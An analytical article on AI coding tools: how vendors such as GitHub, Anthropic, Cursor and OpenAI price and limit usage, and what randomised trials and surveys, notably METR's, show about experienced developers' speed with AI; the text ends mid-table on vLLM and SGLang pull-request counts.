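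Large companies mostly face different terms. Anthropic charges Claude Enterprise customers for each seat plus usage, which draws on a balance shared across the organisation. Some older Enterprise customers still have seats with usage limits, and the summer promotion covered them. Administrators can set spending limits for the organisation, a group or a person, or give a group one monthly amount to share. An employee's spending is uncapped if none of these limits applies to them. The change in the weekly limit from 150 to 125 didn't affect customers billed for usage, whose costs depend on API rates.

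### Cursor, Codex and Google's tools

Cursor changed its pricing a year before GitHub did, and handled the change badly. Its $20 Pro plan had included 500 fast requests a month, or 4 cents each. In June 2025 the company replaced them with $20 of model use at API rates. A single request to an agent can set off dozens of model calls, and the average call in the *TraceLab* sessions cost 11 cents, so a flat price of 4 cents per request was no longer workable. But many customers had not understood the change, and some used up the allowance far sooner than they expected and then got unexpected charges. On 4 July the chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for how the company had handled the change and offered refunds. GitHub gave its customers more warning, with several weeks' notice and a preview of what their bills would have been under the new scheme.

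OpenAI charges individual and business customers differently, much as Anthropic does. Individual ChatGPT subscriptions include Codex. In late 2025 those plans had five-hour and weekly usage limits, and OpenAI began selling credits for use beyond them. Business and Enterprise customers pay by the token instead.

Google first set its usage limits in requests. When it released Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, in June 2025, anyone with a personal account could send 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day for free. That December, it gave paying subscribers to Antigravity, its coding editor for agents, a quota that refreshed every five hours, while free users got a weekly one. Firms that build directly on Google's models pay its API rates.

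The vendors have converged on roughly the same pricing. They charge individuals a fixed fee with a usage limit or an allowance, and they charge large firms by the token.

### Why vendors limit and meter

A flat price attracts the customers who cost the most to serve. Suppose a vendor sells 100 subscriptions at $20 a month. Ninety subscribers use tokens that cost the vendor $5 each per month, and ten run agents all day and cost $200 each. The vendor takes in $2,000 and spends $2,450. Raising the fee to $25 would just cover the cost if everyone stayed, but the lightest users are the most likely to cancel. If half of the 90 light users leave, revenue drops to $1,375 and the cost only to $2,225. Insurers face the same problem, which they call adverse selection, when each rise in the premium drives away healthy customers and leaves the sick ones.

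A usage limit avoids the problem. If the vendor cuts off each of the ten heavy users once that user has cost it $60, its total cost falls to $1,050, and it can keep the fee at $20 for everyone.

A flat fee also gives customers no reason to economise, because extra requests cost them nothing. They may as well use the largest model, leave old files in the context and let an agent run overnight, while the vendor bears the cost.

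Limits also ration scarce computing capacity. Vendors buy or rent chips in advance and cannot add more quickly, so too many long sessions at once slow the service for everybody. A five-hour limit spreads out demand within the day, and a weekly limit holds down the total. In April, GitHub tightened limits on individual plans and stopped some sales, describing these restrictions as measures for reliability and performance. It said it would loosen the limits once token billing began. That makes sense if token billing serves the same purpose as limits, since many customers cut back when they pay for each token.

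A usage limit stops a developer who is fixing an outage at the same point as one who is generating throwaway prototypes. With metered pricing, the firm can decide that the extra usage is worth paying for during an outage. This is probably why vendors that keep limits also sell credits for usage beyond them.

Economists call a fixed fee plus a charge for use a two-part tariff. When a vendor offers several of them, light users choose the small fee and heavy users the large one. Copilot's individual plans work this way. If extra use costs the same as included use, Pro is the cheapest plan for anyone who uses less than $44 of tokens a month at API rates, Pro+ is the cheapest between $44 and $131, and Max is the cheapest above that. For the example session on Opus 5.5, those thresholds are about 10 and 30 sessions a month.

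The choice of scheme matters little to someone who uses a moderate amount and a great deal to someone at either end.

| Monthly use at API rates | Pure metering | Copilot Business (no pooling) | Copilot Max | Claude Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $19 | $100 | $200 |
| $60 | $60 | $60 | $100 | $200 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,900 | $200 |

The bottom right figure comes from one anonymous user quoted by paddo. The user pays $800 a month for four $200 accounts and estimates that they yield $12,000 worth of tokens at API rates, or $3,000 per account. This self-reported guess predates the September cut, and paddo allows that the true value could be 8 times the subscription price rather than 15. At 8 times, each account would still yield $1,600 worth of tokens.

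### Do prices cover the vendors' costs?

People who say that AI coding tools are sold at a loss can mean different things. A subscription may provide more tokens than its fee would buy at API rates. This is clearly true of some accounts, but it does not alone show a loss, because API rates include a margin. The vendor loses money on an account if serving it costs more than the fee. A vendor may also make money on every account but lose money overall, because it has to train the next model.

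Anthropic would break even on the user who got $3,000 of tokens for $200 only if serving those tokens cost no more than a fifteenth of the list price. I doubt its costs are that low, although cached text, which makes up most of an agent's input, may be very cheap to serve. But it doesn't need to break even on such an account if enough other subscribers pay $200 and use little.

The evidence of losses is better for Copilot. In October 2023, when Copilot was still mostly a completion tool, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had been losing an average of more than $20 per user per month on the $10 plan, and as much as $80 on some users. In April 2026, LeadDev reported that, according to internal documents, the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled since January. GitHub said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could no longer sustain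 the old scheme. GitHub had a motive to say this because it was about to raise what some customers pay, but its claim fits the other reports.

Many of the models Copilot offers belong to other companies, so GitHub has to pay for tokens that Anthropic can produce at cost. Cursor has the same disadvantage. This may be part of why Copilot and Cursor stopped measuring usage by the number of requests, while Anthropic still sells flat plans to individuals.

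Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times the revenue. Almost none of the loss came from selling tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained that Anthropic had to record a higher value for notes it owed investors as the company's value rose, and that those notes have in effect already turned into shares. Cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion.

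Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, showed from the filing's quarterly figures that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs. Customers are paying for the chips that serve them, and for much of the research too if those costs include training. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be selling its tokens below cost on average. The filing doesn't show which products earn the money, so API customers could be subsidizing heavy users on flat plans. Positive cash flow can also make a growing company look more profitable than it is, because customers may pay before the computing bills arrive.

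Anthropic has enormous bills still to come. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) called the business thriving but added a $441 billion asterisk for its commitments. Mowshowitz and Parekh both put its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, nearly fifty times the revenue in the filing. Anthropic will presumably pay this over many years, and its revenue has been growing very fast, though Mowshowitz noted that growth slowed in the third quarter. If demand falls short, Anthropic will have paid for chips it can't fully use, and it could cut prices to attract more use or raise them to cover the cost.

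### Will prices rise when the subsidies end?

People who expect prices to rise, as Landymore and Gartner did in June, argue that vendors have been using investors' money to gain market share and will have to recover it. They can point to several changes in 2026 that in effect raised prices for heavy users. GitHub ended its summer bonus, Anthropic cut its weekly limit by a sixth, and OpenAI moved its business customers from flat fees to paying by the token.

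But these changes all reduce the discount that subscribers get relative to API rates. The API rates themselves have fallen quickly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it charged $15 per million input tokens, $1.50 for cached text and $75 for output. The example session would have cost $25.36. On Opus 5.5 in November 2026, it costs $4.43, a drop by a factor of nearly six in eighteen months, or a little over three per year. Even on the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2, the session costs $6.52.

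This understates how quickly a given capability gets cheaper, since Opus 5.5 is much better than Opus 4. A fairer comparison would fix a level of performance and find the cheapest model that reaches it each year. Epoch AI, a research group, did this in March 2025 with a set of benchmarks and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The range is wide because the rate depends heavily on the benchmark and performance level chosen. The benchmarks also consisted mostly of single questions, and an agent that needs more steps can cost more than its token price suggests.

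The trend seems to be continuing for coding agents. In October 2026, Microsoft released Copilot Fusion, which chooses a model or a mix of models for each step of a task. Constantin reported Microsoft's claim that Fusion's strongest version scored within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of coding agents, at half the cost and in 40% less time per task. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed savings of up to 77%. Microsoft picked the comparison, so the typical saving is likely to be smaller.

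I find the second view more convincing for API rates. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and firms can easily switch between them, so any one vendor would find it hard to raise prices. Anthropic also doesn't seem to need higher prices to cover its computing costs. A long chip shortage could change this by giving vendors less reason to compete on price.

Lower rates don't guarantee a lower bill, though, because developers tend to spend the savings on longer sessions, more agents and better models, as the rise in Anthropic's daily average suggests. A firm could get what its developers had in 2025 for a fraction of the price, but few firms seem to want only that.

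The discount on flat plans looks much less secure. Losing it would not affect a firm that already pays by the token, but a small company whose developers rely on $200 subscriptions could see a large increase in costs. At API rates, the account with $3,000 of monthly use would cost fifteen times as much. Even if those rates first fell by a factor of three, it would cost $1,000 a month instead of $200.

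## How much faster do experienced developers work with AI tools?

A firm knows what it spends on tokens, but it has to estimate how many hours they save. Studies since the early days of Copilot have found everything from developers finishing tasks in less than half the usual time to developers taking about a fifth longer. Much of this variation comes from differences in who took part, what they worked on and how recent their tools were.

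Papers in this field often use "20% faster" to mean that a task takes 20% less time, which lets a developer finish 25% more tasks per hour. If each task takes a fraction s less time, a developer can finish 1/(1 − s) times as many per hour.

### The early Copilot trials

The best-known estimate, also the oldest, comes from a randomised trial that Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues published in 2023. Developers recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot needed 55.8% less time than those without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) puts the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, at 21% to 89%. A developer would finish about a quarter more tasks per hour at the low end and nine times as many at the high end. The trial showed that Copilot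 helped with this task, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The experiment is also weak evidence about senior developers. Less experienced participants benefited more, and nobody had to work in an existing code base or pass code review. Becker and colleagues objected that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

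Later trials were closer to ordinary jobs. In August 2026, Thomas searched for studies that had assigned the tools at random and found four, though his list in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (2026) leaves out the Upwork trial. Thomas leads a software team in Germany and says he is not a statistician, but he is careful about who measured what.

One of the four studies took place at Google in the summer of 2024. The company gave 96 of its developers the same task, and those with AI tools took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. The paper's headline figure is 21%, presumably because it adjusts for differences between the developers. The researchers warned that their confidence interval was large and that a result from a single task would not carry over directly to everyday work.

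Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran the largest trial, which covered the 4,867 developers at three companies mentioned in the first section. Randomly selected developers got access to Copilot while doing their normal jobs. Using it raised the number of pull requests they completed each week by about 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%, and Thomas notes that the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance only at Microsoft. Less experienced developers gained more, so 26% is probably too high for a senior team, even one using the same 2022–2023 Copilot.

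Pull request counts are also an unreliable measure of productivity. A developer who splits one change into three triples the count without doing more work, and AI tools may encourage this. Becker and colleagues raised this objection to all the field studies that count commits, pull requests or lines of code.

The last of these trials lasted three weeks and covered 106 developers at a large software company. Some were new to Copilot, some had used it for a while and some had no access to it. The researchers found no change in the number of code changes or pull requests, or in the time spent, yet 84% of the participants reported positive changes in their daily work. The trial was too short and too small to rule out a modest effect. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured results was much larger in the next trial.

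### METR's 2025 trial

METR tried to avoid artificial tasks and measures that AI can inflate. It recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, the developers whose long experience with their own code the first section described. Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. For each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because they had defined the task before the coin flip, using AI could not change what counted as a task.

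When a task was randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models available between February and June 2025. METR supplied the subscriptions and gave each developer a short live training session. On the other tasks, developers could not use any generative AI, including AI code completion. In both cases they submitted a pull request, usually made the changes a reviewer asked for, and reported the time they had spent before and after the review. The result therefore includes time spent fixing work the reviewer did not like, which a set task with automatic tests leaves out.

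The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

so that a negative number is a time saving. They found S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, the developers took longer when they could use AI.

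The raw averages differ by more, 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts from before the coin flip. The 19% figure corrects for that. Other ways of running the calculation also showed a slowdown, so the direction is fairly solid for this group. The size is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from a negligible 2% to a severe 39%.

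The developers did not notice that AI was slowing them down. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected on average to take 76 minutes with it, and after the study they believed they had taken 80. They had actually taken 119. METR also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists forecast time savings of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%, both further from the actual result than the developers' own estimates.

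The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they could not tell how AI affected the time they took. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks that allowed AI and 0.59 for the others.

### Why did the maintainers slow down?

The slowdown is more surprising because developers who were allowed to use AI on a task could choose not to. They still used it in about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks for which METR had labelled screen recordings, so they must either have misjudged its effect on their speed or preferred it for some other reason.

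METR considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is the overconfidence just described, which led people to use the tool where it did not help. Another is that the projects were large and old, and developers reported that AI performed worse in such projects. A third is that much of what a contributor needs to know about these projects is not written down, such as which odd-looking piece of code has to stay as it is. A fourth is the developers' own knowledge, as they lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help.

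The fifth is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. METR's researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of the hours worked, and labelled what the developer was doing at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and, to some extent, doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9% of their time and waiting for it took 4%.

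The most common objection is that the participants didn't know how to use Cursor. Only seven of the 16 (44%) had used it before, and people do get better at writing prompts. METR found about the same slowdown among developers with prior Cursor experience, and no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it. This evidence is weak because so few participants had prior experience. METR warned that it had too little data to test each explanation separately, and it left this question and nine others open.

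Another open question is whether AI made the tasks larger. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. Some of the extra code may have been useful, such as more thorough tests. But if the same work took 19% longer and produced 47% more lines, developers wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour. A manager who measured productivity by counting lines would have reported a gain even though the tool slowed the work.

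METR found evidence against six possible explanations for its result, including outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. Only 3 of 54 recordings showed developers cheating by using AI on tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

The researchers said that AI tools could well save developers a lot of time on new projects or in code they don't know, and that more reliable models might speed up even this group. They had early evidence of this. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on some of these projects without human help, it often got the core of the change right but left out documentation, tests or formatting that the project required.

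### METR's follow-up and what went wrong with it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading quickly. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again assigned tasks by coin flip. It published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but did not trust them.

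The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither saving is statistically significant. Still, the returning developers came from a group that was 19% slower with AI in the spring, and a swing that large would be unlikely to come from chance alone. However, six of the 16 did not return, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

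| Trial | AI tools | Participants | Change in time per task | Tasks per hour compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, published 2023 | Early Copilot | Freelancers on Upwork | −56% (−89% to −21%) | 2.3 times |
| Google, summer 2024 | Google's choice of AI tools | 96 of its developers | −21% (wide interval) | 1.3 times |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 16 open-source maintainers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.8 times |
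| METR's follow-up, from August 2025 | Developers' choice, increasingly agents | 10 of the same maintainers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.2 times |
| METR's follow-up, from August 2025 | Developers' choice, increasingly agents | 47 new open-source developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 times |

(The trial by Cui and colleagues is missing because it counted pull requests and did not time tasks.)

METR (2026) explained that its main problem was that the comparison requires developers who will work without AI half the time, and they were becoming harder to find. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they were the ones who expected the most from the tools. One original participant said they were torn because they wanted to help but also really liked using AI. The trial therefore measured developers who were less enthusiastic about AI.

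Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had also held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Holding back such tasks lowers the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 70% on the other two. Over all ten tasks, the developer saves 4.4 hours out of 20, or 22%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

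Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were those that would have taken longest, the average time without AI came out too low, and AI looked less useful than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. At $150, developers had a good reason to put up with a few afternoons of slower work, but $50 is less than half of what a senior developer costs an employer per hour. METR believes that higher expectations of AI caused most of the problem and that the lower pay added to it. Both changed between the two trials, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

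The first trial also assumed that developers could say how long a task had taken, which is harder when they use agents. If an agent works on a bug for 40 minutes, the developer might spend ten minutes instructing it and checking the result, and the other 30 on something else. The developer could reasonably record either ten minutes or 40. If the bug would have taken an hour by hand, the saving is 83% on the first count and 33% on the second. Running several agents at once makes the time per task even harder to record.

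Developers also told METR that they took on different kinds of work when they had agents, and that the finished product was not always the same. Some wrote more tests or documentation with AI. The difference in time with and without AI can therefore reflect differences in the work as well as in speed.

The refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks all bias the estimated saving downward, while the problems with timing and quality could bias it either way. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its figures, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data only very weak evidence for how much faster. It also noted that only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, which limits the error. However, the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI, whose token bills a firm most wants to justify.

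Thomas had cited the 19% slowdown in his own articles but took it back after reading the follow-up. He argued that anyone who still presents it as proof makes the same mistake as vendors do in their press releases, in the opposite direction. He is right about current tools, but the figure is a better measurement of how those 16 developers worked with early 2025 tools than he allows, because developers grew more reluctant to work without AI as agents spread later that year. However, METR could not rule out that some heavy AI users had avoided the first trial too.

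*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more favorable case from the same months. An engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco built a digital signature system in August and September 2025 with the help of four AI agents. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's own systems, and finished in three sprints of three weeks what the bank had planned as six sprints for a team of four. The only comparison is with that plan, because no second team built the same system without AI. The engineer also collected the data. The bank's scoring system gave more points to the kind of work that came late in the project, which exaggerated the improvement from sprint to sprint.

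The case is still useful evidence to weigh against METR's first trial, where developers' deep knowledge of the code left little for the AI to add. At the bank, the same kind of knowledge let the engineer write precise instructions and catch mistakes, and the paper lists it as a condition of the project's success. The type of work may explain the difference. The maintainers were fixing short, specific problems in code they knew thoroughly, while the engineer was building five new features and could hand the routine parts entirely to the AI.

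### What developers say about their own speed

Trials take months, and the tools have changed by the time the results are published, so firms and researchers often just ask developers how much faster they work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months.

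The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can work three times as fast with AI and produce much less than three times the value, because AI changes which tasks they take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed gain looks enormous. But without AI the researcher would not have built it, because it isn't important to the project. Suppose a developer works 40 hours and spends ten of them on dashboards and scripts that would have taken 70 hours by hand. The other 30 hours go on their usual work at the usual pace. All of this would have taken 100 hours by hand, so the developer is 2.5 times as fast. But if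 the dashboards and scripts are worth only as much as five hours of usual work, the value of the week falls from 40 hours of usual work to 35. Most people presumably choose better than this, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree without anyone noticing.

For a firm, value is the number that matters, and even that number may be too high. METR gives several reasons to be sceptical.

- Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, so they may have corrected for it, though they may also have corrected too much or simply do a different kind of work.
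- Seven respondents claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers and did not, which suggests that people found them hard.
- Only about 2% of the people that METR emailed replied, and half of all the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the sample probably leans toward people who like the tools.

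The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, equivalent to a time saving of about 23%. METR's 16 maintainers had predicted almost exactly that saving from the tools of that spring, but in the randomized trial their tasks took 19% longer with AI. The survey respondents were different people answering a different question, so their estimate does not directly contradict the trial result. Still, memory seems to be a poor check on a forecast when both come from the same impression of how the work felt.

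AI tools may feel faster than they are because reading through a draft can be easier than writing the code, and easy work seems to pass quickly. Some of the maintainers in METR's study said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterward. METR could not determine whether participants had knowingly traded speed for comfort. If they had, the tool still benefited them, but a firm that pays for it to get more software would not be getting that.

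Surveys still have some value, though. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so part of the gap between their results may reflect real improvement in the tools. When METR made this comparison, only its own 2025 trial had measured both actual and self-reported speed in the same developers.

### Trials in 2026

In several newer trials, researchers set the tasks, as METR had suggested in February, which avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI. The results are less directly useful to a firm that wants to know how much faster its senior staff will be with AI.

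Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers. Those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension test afterwards, unless they had used the AI to explain things instead of handing the work over to it. The result is about learning, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it. It matters for senior developers because they rely on their knowledge of the code to catch a model's mistakes. If delegating to an agent keeps them from building that knowledge on new projects, they could lose some of the time they save now to slower reviews later.

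*How Do Developers Interact with AI* (2026) compared 62 developers using AI assistants with 14 working without them on short Java and Python tasks, with a limit of 25 minutes. The group with AI completed more of every part of the work. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison group had only 14 people, and 25 minutes is too short for most of the things that slowed METR's maintainers down. The AI users rated the tasks as slightly more demanding, mentally and physically.

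The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published on 30 November 2026. Every participant had to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

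This design solves several of the follow-up's problems. Developers never had to work without AI, so they had little reason to refuse to take part, and they could not withhold a favourite task. METR also counted the time people spent actively working, which makes more sense when agents do some of the work alone.

But the pilot does not show how fast either group would have been by hand. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast as people without AI on this task, then Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gives them no advantage, the figure for Fable 5 is 1.8. If it slows them down as much as the 2025 tools slowed METR's maintainers, the figure is about 1.5. The pilot's 1.8 measures the benefit of switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it is not directly comparable with the 18% or 19% from the earlier trials.

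The task also suits an AI unusually well, because an agent can check a script's running time after every attempt, try many ideas and keep the ones that work. The maintainers in 2025, however, faced reviewers who cared about style, tests and unwritten rules. An upgrade that nearly halves the time on a task like this may do much less for work like theirs.

The pilot does add to the evidence that better models save people time, and the step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 took only part of a year. Every earlier figure in this section now looks dated. The models in METR's first trial came out before agents like Claude Code were common, and the second trial began a full year before the current generation of models. Experienced developers in late 2026 probably save more time than the 4% to 18% found in the second trial, both because that trial undercounted the saving and because the tools have improved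 since. How much more depends heavily on the work, and a firm would be unwise to rely on its developers' own estimates.

### How researchers measure productivity

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Wittig and colleagues found 187 different measures of productivity, or of something closely related to it, in the 45 papers they reviewed, while the typical paper used only about five. Some researchers timed tasks, while others counted pull requests, examined code quality or asked people how they felt. Even the time to complete a task was recorded in different ways, including minutes on a clock, a percentage guess, a rating on a scale and a theme in interviews.

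The answer depends on the kind of measure used. Wittig and colleagues sorted 167 results from the papers that set out to study productivity directly.

| Kind of result | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| What researchers measured objectively | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |
| General tendencies that the papers describe | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0% |
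| Statistically tested effects | 54% | 32% | 13% | 1% |

(The top two rows and the bottom two divide up the same body of results in different ways, except that the second pair leaves out the results that papers reported as shares of respondents.)

Most results are positive for every type of evidence, which counts against the view that the tools do nothing. But the results favor AI more when the evidence is more subjective. Some papers contributed several results, so the results are not all independent, and the review treats the comparison as exploratory. The pattern agrees with what METR and the trial of 106 developers found when they compared developers' impressions with measurements.

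Some of this optimism can come from the wording of questionnaires. Many ask people whether they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean either that nothing changed or that the tool slowed them down, so a survey made up of such questions can hardly detect a loss of productivity.

Only six of the 45 studies followed their participants over a long period, and 34 observed them only once, so there is little evidence on whether people get better with the tools over months or whether the first enthusiasm wears off. Researchers also rarely examined what might explain their results. Among the 27 papers that studied productivity directly, Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that might have influenced the outcome, such as experience with AI or the difficulty of the task. Nearly half of these came from METR's 2025 trial alone,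 while the typical paper discussed one.

Two patterns appeared in more than one study. Developers with more experience of the tools tended to do better with them, and gains tended to shrink as tasks got more complex. These patterns can have opposite effects for senior developers, who may have both the hardest tasks and the most practice with the tools.

The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the studies differ too much for one to be meaningful. Usually, two results can be compared by direction but not by size. The reviewers suggest that researchers ask under which conditions AI assistants raise productivity, rather than whether they do in general. They also suggest that researchers state clearly in each study whether they are reporting what people felt, what people did or what a statistical test confirmed.

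## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

The trials so far timed developers on single tasks. Customers don't benefit from a finished task until someone has reviewed the code, tested it, merged it with other developers' changes and released it. AI tools can therefore shorten the coding without making the release any earlier.

### When only part of the job speeds up

Suppose coding takes up a share p of a developer's working time, and a tool cuts that part by a fraction s. If nothing else changes, the same output now needs only 1 − ps of the old time, so output per hour rises to G times its old level:

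$$G = \frac{1}{1 - ps}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. A developer who spends 30% of the week coding and now codes twice as fast (s = 50%) gets 1/(1 − 0.15), or 1.18 times, as much done. Even if the tool did all the coding instantly, the developer would get only 1.43 times as much done, because the other 70% of the week's work would take as long as before.

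Estimates of p vary widely. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* quotes two. The consulting firm Bain estimated that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median one coded for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week.

| Share of working time spent coding | Gain in output if coding takes half the time | Gain if coding takes no time |
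|---|---|---|
| 11% (Software.com) | 6% | 12% |
| 25% (Bain, low end) | 14% | 33% |
| 35% (Bain, high end) | 21% | 54% |
| 60% (an agent that also helps with other work) | 43% | 150% |

(The post itself gives 15% to 25% for a doubling of coding speed on Bain's shares, which is a little too high.)

The top rows are probably too pessimistic for late 2026. Agents can also write tests, trace bugs and explain unfamiliar code, so p covers more of the week. METR's trials timed whole tasks, including fixes after review, so their results apply to far more than 52 minutes a day. If Software.com counted only active editing, it left out the time developers spend working out what to type.

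The formula also assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before. If AI adds work elsewhere equal to a share r of the old working time, the result becomes 1/(1 − ps + r). If a developer spends 12 hours coding, 8 reviewing colleagues' code and 20 on everything else, halving the coding time cuts the total for the same output from 40 hours to 34, a gain of 18%. If reviewing also rises from 8 hours to 12, the total is 38 hours and the gain is 5%, and if it rises to 14, the gain disappears.

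### Why review time can rise so sharply

On a team, code also has to wait for other people to review it. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 24. If AI raises the number written to 30, the team can finish only 24, and the review queue grows by six a week. The team writes 50% more pull requests but finishes only 20% more.

Waiting times climb well before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where work arrives at random and some items take longer than others, the average time from submission to the end of review is

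$$W = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

If 20 changes arrive each week and reviewers can handle 24, the average time in review, including waiting, is a quarter of a week, or a little over one working day. If arrivals rise by 16% to 23.2, the average is 1.25 weeks, five times as long. This happens even if reviewers work at the same speed and the code is no worse, because reviewers have lost most of the spare capacity that absorbed busy days.

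Survey responses suggest that developers' work is shifting toward checking code. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both surveys. In the second, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only one of six activities on which the average respondent reported spending more time than before AI, and the increase was slight. Neither the time spent creating code nor the time spent checking it changed significantly between the surveys, but the balance shifted significantly toward checking.

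Vella and Blincoe propose a separate category, supervisory engineering work, for directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. Engineers may not count these activities as review or testing, so they could go unrecorded on a time sheet with the usual headings.

In both surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened their mental effort, concentration or the speed of feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Changes in these ratings were not associated with changes in perceived productivity, so a manager who asks only about productivity would miss the deterioration. The study did not measure output, had no comparison group without AI, and ended just as agents were beginning to spread.

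### More pull requests, and more people writing them

vLLM and SGLang are open-source projects that make software for running large language models. Together they merged, or accepted into the product, a total of 33,228 pull requests up to June 2026, according to *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026).

| Monthly average | vLLM, Feb–Sep 2023 | vLLM, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 | SGLang, Jan–May 2024 | SGLang, Jan 2025–Jun 2026 |
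|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| People who wrote them | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
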